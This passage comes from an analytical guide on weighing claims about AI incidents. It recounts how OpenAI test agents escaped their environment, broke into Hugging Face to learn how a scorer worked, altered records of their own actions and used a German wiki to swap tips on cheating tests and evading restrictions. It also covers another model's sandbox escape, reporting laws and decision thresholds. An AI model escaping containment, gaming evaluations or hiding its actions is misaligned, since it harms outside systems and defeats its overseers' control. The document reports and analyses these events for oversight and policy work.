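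Hugging Face did not know who was responsible or which model had powered the agents. The model might have been a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or one that anyone could download and run without safeguards. The table compares what the public knew with what the two companies later said they had known.

| July 2026 | What the public knew | What the companies knew |
|---|---|---|
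| 11–13 | Nothing | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. |
| 16 | An unidentified AI system had broken into Hugging Face | No change |
| 17 | No change | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its data |
| 19 | No change | An alert at OpenAI flagged odd activity in its research network, with no visible link to Hugging Face |
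| 20 | OpenAI had described a separate escape by one of its models | The companies compared evidence and found that it matched |
| 21 | OpenAI's models were responsible | No change |

Until 21 July, a reader could have attributed the breach to a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service, a security researcher who had gone too far, or a developer's own test that had got out of control. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) treated it as a sign that hackers were starting to let AI run their attacks, which was the natural assumption.

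Two clues suggested that the intruder was a developer's runaway test. Hugging Face noted that the software directing the agents seemed to be based on a tool for security research. Then, on 20 July, OpenAI said it had paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A reader who had given this explanation a 3 per cent chance, and judged each clue three times as likely if it was true, would have raised the probability to about 22 per cent. That is far from proof, but only a handful of companies had models capable of such an attack, and a reporter could have asked all of them.

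### How the records matched

On 20 July, investigators at OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. The investigators contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service in its own evidence.

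This is about as strong as independent corroboration gets, because each company collected its evidence without the other's help and the details were too specific to match by chance. OpenAI deserves some credit for coming forward within a day of making the connection, but Hugging Face already had the server's name and might have identified OpenAI anyway.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* summarised a Wall Street Journal report on the delay. OpenAI says it didn't know for about nine of the ten days and told Hugging Face on the day it found out, although the headline suggests it knew throughout and kept quiet. Its message of 17 July fits its account, but a company hiding its role might also have written to learn what Hugging Face knew. Ignorance still seems much more likely than concealment, because a company trying to hide its role would hardly have sent Hugging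 Face the matching credentials.

### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability. The test, ExploitGym, requires a model to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The models had escaped an environment without direct internet access to look for the test's answers on Hugging Face.

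OpenAI also said in the announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the activity behind the 19 July alert, but this was later activity in OpenAI's own network. The alert came six days after the agents' intrusion at Hugging Face had ended and three days after Hugging Face had announced it. Someone who read only the announcement could easily have thought that OpenAI's own team had caught the Hugging Face intrusion.

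A week later OpenAI added that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never meant to sell, and that the models had used other people's accounts on four outside services. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) listed what OpenAI had still not disclosed, including when it realised that its models were responsible.

Most of the answers came on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traced the trouble to May, when agents meant to work separately began leaving each other notes in a shared software store. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access late that month. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. In early July the agents'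 activity knocked the software store offline. OpenAI repaired it, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI had information that should have prevented the attack, but the people who could have stopped the tests had not understood it. OpenAI wrote that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or see its significance. Outsiders cannot check this because the evidence is in the company's internal messages.

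Two research groups that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them had joined the attack. They also corrected the earlier account of the motive. The agents already knew how to produce the answers when they attacked Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it look as if they had found the answers honestly. OpenAI gave the same explanation in its own report, and added that the attack was unnecessary because its version of the scorer didn't check how a model had found an answer.

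### What stayed in dispute

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at 7 to 13 July. This left out the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which went on until 19 July. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the investigators had only a few days in the company's offices. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued that these terms ruled out a truly independent investigation. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for future access.

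These objections matter more for some findings than for others. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. They used these transcripts to contradict OpenAI's first account of the motive, which suggests they weren't simply protecting their host. But they studied what the agents did, and nobody has independently checked what managers knew in May and June.

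Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objected to the idea of rogue machines. She argued that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomous models makes OpenAI's products look powerful while excusing the company. This is mostly a dispute about blame, because both sides accept that the agents broke in without being told to. The dismissed alarm of 27 June supports her charge of carelessness. It is less clear that ordinary precautions would have been enough, since the agents exploited previously unknown flaws.

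### The German wiki

OpenAI was fairly open in its response to Hugging Face, but at the time it was keeping quiet about another incident. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, published on 4 September, described what outside researchers had found while searching the web for traces of AI agents. Agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers, turning it into a message board for tips on cheating in tests and getting around OpenAI's restrictions.

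About half of the accounts had names suggesting a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but this was weak evidence on its own because anyone can choose such a name. Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. The visitor records were stronger evidence. The agents' activity stopped abruptly after people connected with OpenAI had visited the site, according to Nolan, and a prankster would have had no reason to stop then.

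Seetharaman and Satter also cited two people who said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept the matter quiet. OpenAI confirmed the next day that the agents were its own. In the statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had regarded the episode as similar to misbehaviour already described in its research publications, but it did not say when it had found out. The visitor records support the two sources, since they suggest that someone at OpenAI knew about the site before the story appeared, but they don't show whether that person told the company's leaders.

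Four people told the reporters that attempts to widen the investigation had met resistance inside OpenAI, including from legal advisers. OpenAI said it was false that "our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident". This denies only part of the claim, which remains uncorroborated. The denial does not cover resistance from people outside the legal team, and opposing a wider investigation is not quite the same as discouraging one into the wiki. Nolan went further than the original when summarizing it, saying that executives had pressed employees to keep quiet.

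Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that by 9 September researchers had found traces of agents on at least 12 more sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a schoolteacher. Hugging Face had a security team that could detect an intruder within days and reconstruct what it had done. DseWiki's moderator had been deleting the agents' pages since June, but the public heard nothing until researchers happened to look. Reports of incidents will therefore tend to come from well-equipped victims, even if agents affect small sites more often.

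### Anthropic's disclosures

In the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios. Anthropic had disclosed a similar incident in April, in its assessment of Mythos Preview. Researchers had told an early version of that model to try to escape from a closed test environment. It succeeded and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on public websites.

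Anthropic itself first reported these incidents, so they hardly count as concealed. But Anthropic and Meta made their disclosures only after OpenAI's, when the public was paying attention and an outside discovery would have been especially embarrassing. Until then, the two companies' silence was almost no evidence of whether their models had broken into other people's systems.

The disclosures also raise the base rate. In mid-July, 3 per cent was a defensible estimate of the chance that a developer's test had caused an unexplained AI break-in. By September, three leading developers had admitted to incidents of this kind, so the estimate for a similar rumour should have started much higher.

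### What companies must report

OpenAI argued in September that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour by models, and promised to publish its own framework. Some legal duties already existed. As of December 2026, rules are in force in California and the European Union, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
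|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights; death; other serious harm | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
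| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, lists three triggers for reporting, all of which require actual harm. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights and nobody got hurt, the developer would therefore not have to report it under SB 53. The European code would require a report within five days.

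The Californian law has a fourth trigger, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It applies only outside tests designed to provoke such deception, and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that American transparency laws would not cover the incidents at OpenAI. He is probably right about the wiki incident, but the Hugging Face incident is less clear. A regulator could argue that the fourth trigger applied there, because some of the agents altered records of their own actions and ExploitGym was a test of hacking rather than deception.

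Nolan attributed the European deadlines to the AI Act, but the act only requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The specific deadlines come from the voluntary code, which OpenAI has signed and Meta has not. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories. A standard did exist, contrary to OpenAI's claim, but OpenAI was right that it has a gap.

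Penalties differ too. According to McGuireWoods (2025), only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is little for a company with billions in revenue. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Who may speak up

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. CalMatters (2025) described them as employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or breaking the law. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company.

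An engineer in another department who came across the wiki messages might not qualify for protection under SB 53. The law also doesn't protect talking to a journalist, which is how the public learned that OpenAI had known about the wiki. The RAISE Act adds no protection. The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but someone employed in San Francisco by an American company would find them hard to use.

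Companies can promise more than the law requires. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) says the company will protect employees from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith. An employee has to trust the company to keep that promise, even if the dispute is about the company's own conduct.

Most AI employees have no protected legal route for reporting an incident, so their anonymity is weak evidence of whether they are honest. Someone who has such a route and still goes to a newspaper may want publicity, or may already have tried the legal route without success.

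### When silence means something

A company's silence is stronger evidence that it has had no incident when it has a duty to report incidents, because companies that have had one are then less likely to stay silent. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a company has had a serious incident this year, and that companies without incidents never report one. If there is no duty and companies voluntarily disclose 10 per cent of incidents, silence lowers the probability only to 18 per cent. If a duty leads them to publish 80 per cent of incidents, silence lowers it to 5 per cent.

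That calculation assumes that companies notice their incidents. If they notice only half of them and report 80 per cent of those, silence lowers the probability to 13 per cent. California's reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its models badly can stay silent without breaking the law. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly, so a duty to report would not have produced an earlier warning.

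It also assumes that the incident meets the legal definition. Even with a well-enforced reporting duty, the public would not learn of an event like the India test, because a skipped safety review harms nobody directly. At most, it might violate a developer's published safety framework, which SB 53 requires large developers to follow. The 2023 intrusion would probably not meet California's definition either, since the intruder took no weights and caused no injury. A company's silence about such incidents is therefore no more informative now than it was then.

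The largest gap in SB 53's incident reporting is that the reports are confidential. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that public-records laws do not apply to them. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary without names, which will help readers estimate how common incidents are but not assess a rumour about one company. For example, if there is a 20 per cent chance that a company has had an incident, and the regulator hears of 80 per cent of incidents but the public hears of only 10 per cent, then hearing nothing lowers that chance to about 5 per cent for the regulator and 18 per cent for the public.

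Outsiders can ask the company directly, since a refusal to answer may be more informative than silence. After the attack on Hugging Face, two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Pat Ryan, asked OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan said that the company had refused to answer. There were other cases, but the refusal was only modest evidence of them, because companies often refuse such requests on legal advice.

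They can also ask the regulator. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. If the report arrived in July or August, OpenAI had told its regulator about the incident while withholding it from the public. If it arrived after 4 September, OpenAI had reported the incident only after journalists exposed it.

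## Deciding what to do before the facts are known

A minister who hears that intruders have stolen an AI laboratory's model weights may have to respond before the company or its regulator has answered any questions. Waiting is also a decision, and a harmful one if the report is true. The minister therefore needs to estimate how likely the theft is and decide how likely it must be to justify a given response. A 5 per cent chance of theft may justify checking the network records, but it does not justify publicly accusing anyone.

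Doctors have the same problem when they must decide on treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes an influential method for such decisions, and it applies to claims about AI with little change.

### Two thresholds

Suppose that an outside audit of the laboratory costs *C* and that a theft would cause a loss *L*. The audit would avert a share *s* of that loss, for example by letting the laboratory warn the government before the thief could use the model. If *p* is the probability of theft, the expected loss without an audit is *pL*. With an audit, the expected total is *C* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L*. The audit is worth paying for when the second figure is smaller, which means

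*p* > *C* / *sL*

An audit that costs $2 million and would avert half of a $100 million loss pays above 2/50, or 4 per cent.

A public accusation does harm *F* if it is false, perhaps through sanctions on an innocent company, and brings a gain *G* if it is true, perhaps by deterring other thieves. On average it is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*F*, which is positive when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *G*)

If the harm is $200 million and the gain $50 million, the threshold is 200/(200 + 50), or 80 per cent. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives medical versions of both formulas, with a treatment's side effects in place of the cost of an audit or the harm from a false accusation.

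After the first news report, the probability of theft at the invented laboratory was 17 per cent. At that probability, the audit would cost $2 million and prevent an average of $8.5 million in losses, while an accusation would lead to an average loss of about $158 million. The minister should therefore order the audit but not accuse anyone.

All these sums are illustrative, and some changes would reverse the answer:

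| Assumption | Threshold | At 17 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Audit, original figures | 4% | Audit |
| The audit costs $10 million | 20% | Do not audit |
| The audit averts only a tenth of the loss | 20% | Do not audit |
| The theft would cost $1 billion | 0.4% | Audit |
| Accusation, original figures | 80% | Do not accuse |
| A false accusation does $50 million of harm | 50% | Do not accuse |
| A true accusation brings a gain of $1 billion | 17% | Too close to call |

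A decision can be clear even when the probability behind it is uncertain. With priors from 0.5 to 10 per cent, the chance of theft after the same news report ranges from 5 to 53 per cent. Throughout that range the audit is worth doing and the accusation isn't, so the minister doesn't have to settle the prior first.

The answer also depends on who bears the loss. If the laboratory would bear only $20 million of the $100 million loss, its own threshold for the audit is 2/10, or 20 per cent. A laboratory that cared only about its own money would therefore decline the audit at 17 per cent, even though the public would gain from it. This is a reason for a government to require the audit or pay for it.

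Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability and once in the loss. With theft, matching the loss to the exact claim avoids such errors. If one theft of weights in ten leads to $1 billion of damage and the rest do no harm, *L* is $100 million for the claim "someone copied the weights". For "someone copied the weights and did damage with them", *L* is $1 billion but the probability is a tenth as large. Combining the first claim's probability with the second claim's loss makes the audit look ten times as valuable as it is.

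Pauker and Kassirer also recommend withholding treatment below one probability threshold, treating at once above a higher one, and testing in between. Suppose the audit detects 80 per cent of thefts and wrongly reports one at 2 per cent of laboratories that had none. If the minister accuses only after a positive result, the audit is worth 0.8*pG* − 0.02(1 − *p*)*F* − *C*. With the original figures, this is positive when *p* is above about 14 per cent, and it exceeds the value of an immediate accusation until *p* reaches about 94 per cent. So when an audit is available, an 80 per cent probability of theft is no longer enough to justify an accusation without one.

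The decision also depends on how often the audit wrongly reports theft. If it does so at 2 per cent of innocent laboratories, a positive result would raise the probability of theft from 17 per cent to 89 per cent, which is enough for an accusation. At 5 per cent, a positive result would raise it only to 77 per cent, and the minister should still say nothing in public.

### Objections to the arithmetic

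Nobody knows what the theft of a frontier model would cost, so the $100 million figure may look falsely precise. The minister can instead calculate how large the loss would have to be to justify an audit. With a 17 per cent chance that the claim is true, a $2 million audit is worthwhile if it would avert more than about $12 million of loss. It is easier to judge whether a theft would cost more than $12 million than to estimate its exact cost. At the same probability, the gain from a correct accusation would need to be nearly five times the harm from a false one.

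This works badly for catastrophes. If the loss is $1 trillion, the same audit is worth its cost at a probability of 1 in 250,000, so almost any rumour would justify it. Almost any rumour would also justify much more drastic measures, some of which carry catastrophic risks of their own. This problem has no generally accepted solution. A partial remedy is to set a fixed budget for precautions and spend it where the probability times the avoidable loss is highest, while counting the dangers that each precaution creates.

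People also disagree about values. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much the decision-maker minds the harm of acting compared with the harm of the disease. Someone who minds the cost of an audit twice as much would set the threshold for auditing at 8 per cent instead of 4. Djulbegovic and colleagues acknowledge that few doctors use the original model, partly because its thresholds look implausible compared with what doctors do. It seems best to use the formulas to find which assumption a decision depends on, and then debate that assumption.

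A low threshold produces many false alarms. If the minister audits every claim judged 17 per cent likely to be true, about five audits in six will find nothing, and people may stop paying attention. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false. Deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher when that share was one standard deviation higher.

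The formula can include lost attention as a cost. At 17 per cent, the audit is still worth doing if each one that finds nothing does less than about $8 million of damage to later warnings. Confidential audits should do less damage than public alerts because fewer people hear about them. Stating the probability may also help. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people decided whether to treat a town's roads against ice. They followed advice less often when it had produced more false alarms, but they followed it more often and made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of frost. Ministers and security staff may react differently.

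An adversary who knows the threshold can plant reports to provoke a response. In 1983 the KGB planted an anonymous letter in an Indian newspaper. The letter alleged that the American military had created the AIDS virus, and the story spread to dozens of countries. A similar letter about an AI laboratory would cost almost nothing to write and could trigger a $2 million audit or sanctions on a competitor.

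Planted reports weaken the evidence from real ones. If adversaries planted enough stories to cut a news report's likelihood ratio from ten to two, the report would raise a prior of 2 per cent to just under 4 per cent, and the audit would no longer be worth its cost. Nobody appears to have measured how often governments or competitors plant stories about AI companies, so that adjustment is a guess. A more dependable defence is to start with a small check, such as a day spent on the network records, and to commission the full audit only if the check reveals something that whoever wrote the report could not have invented.

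Finally, measures meant to be temporary can last for decades. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than 45 years later. The committee that runs the US Entity List can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. Governments sometimes reverse themselves quickly, though. Export controls made Anthropic suspend Fable in June 2026, but the suspension lasted less than three weeks.

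The estimated cost of a restriction should include the chance that it becomes permanent. Suppose a restriction costs $1 million a month, should last three months and would prevent $50 million of losses if the claim is true. It is worth imposing if the claim has more than a 6 per cent chance of being true. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the restriction will last ten years, its expected cost rises from $3 million to $38 million, and the claim must be more than 76 per cent likely to justify it. A restriction that expires unless someone produces new evidence is therefore worth imposing at a much lower probability than one that continues until someone objects.

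### What to ask for

A policymaker can often make a claim easier to check, and should start by ordering the company to preserve its records, because companies routinely delete them. For a suspected theft, these are the storage and network logs. For an incident, they also include internal messages and the models' transcripts. Preserving records costs little, and a policymaker can order it without accusing anyone. The company should keep a copy that the people under suspicion can't alter.

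Old records can contain incidents that nobody has noticed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth, from January, which the search had missed. Staff found the missing transcripts seven months later, in August, while gathering material for METR, the research group that had also examined the attack on Hugging Face. They found the case only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts and was about to give some of them to an outsider. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found nothing else as serious.

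Confidential access lets a third party read what a company will not publish. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, was low as of July. In the public version, it admitted that its monitoring did not cover all use of AI agents and could be disabled in simple ways, but it left out the specific weaknesses. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), the stated reason was to keep them out of search engines and training data.

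Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version for METR. Their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading the internal version, they broadly shared Anthropic's estimate of the risk but thought less of the basis for it, a distinction that a reader of the public version could not have made.

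Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed only the internal report, not the underlying records. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions.

METR had much better access for its next project. Between August and October, its staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. The public statement was accurate, but it would also have been accurate if the speed-up had been only 1.2. The private figures allowed METR to conclude,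 in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk was low but that the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

This time the public had to take more on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative. The business committee of Britain's House of Commons asked for the full text. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for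 a confidential copy by 11 December. The request is reasonable, because the committee could check METR's judgement without revealing anything to competitors.

Some critics doubt that METR can check Anthropic. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the company, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed such ties. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and Bot Mutiny reports that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

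METR's criticisms of Anthropic suggest that it is not merely endorsing the company. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but judged the company's evidence too weak to support it. But Gyges is right that the access is voluntary. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September the company declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. Only a legal right of access would prevent such refusals.

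Until then, a policymaker can at least insist on good terms for investigations. The investigators should choose the questions, or publish who did. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions before METR's August inquiry at the company. OpenAI could redact the result, but METR stated that the company had cut nothing important to the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a similar statement covering four companies. Every confidential review should state whether redactions removed anything important to its conclusions, so that readers can lower their confidence if they did.

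A sealed, dated statement records what each side knew and when. The accuser writes down its evidence, the accused writes down its own account, and each deposits the document with a regulator or publishes a hash of it, as Anthropic and OpenAI could do with their cryptography findings. If Michael Kratsios had sealed a statement in July 2026, an auditor could now see whether the government had direct evidence that Moonshot used Fable, or only evidence of heavy traffic to Claude. A sealed statement can still be false, so a named official or executive should sign it and accept the legal risk.

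The policymaker should also set a review date and name the person responsible for the review. On that date, the analyst re-estimates the probability using any new records, and any temporary restriction ends unless the evidence has improved.

### A one-page record

The template below covers one claim. The right-hand column shows how an analyst might fill it in for the invented laboratory after two news sites carried the story.

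| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | One event, with who, what and when | Intruders copied the full weights of the laboratory's newest model before 1 December 2026 |
| Grade | Letter and number, with a line on the source's access and motive | F3. Unnamed engineer; access and motive unknown |
| Origin of each report | Who saw the event or the records; count copies once | Site A quotes the engineer. Site B repeats site A. One origin |
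| Rival explanations | Each alternative, with its probability | Lesser breach 30%, honest mistake 33%, planted story 20% |
| Probability | A figure, and a range if the prior is uncertain | 17%. Range 5–53% for priors of 0.5–10% |
| Confidence | Low, moderate or high, and why | Low. One source, and the base rate is a guess |
| Response | Each step, with its threshold | Preserve the logs now. Audit (pays above 4%). No public accusation (needs at least 80%) |
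| What would change the judgement | Findings that would raise or lower the probability | Raise: a transfer large enough for the weights, or a copy on sale. Lower: complete network records with no such transfer |
| Review | Date, person responsible, and what ends by default | 15 March 2027. Head of the cyber unit. Any restriction lapses |
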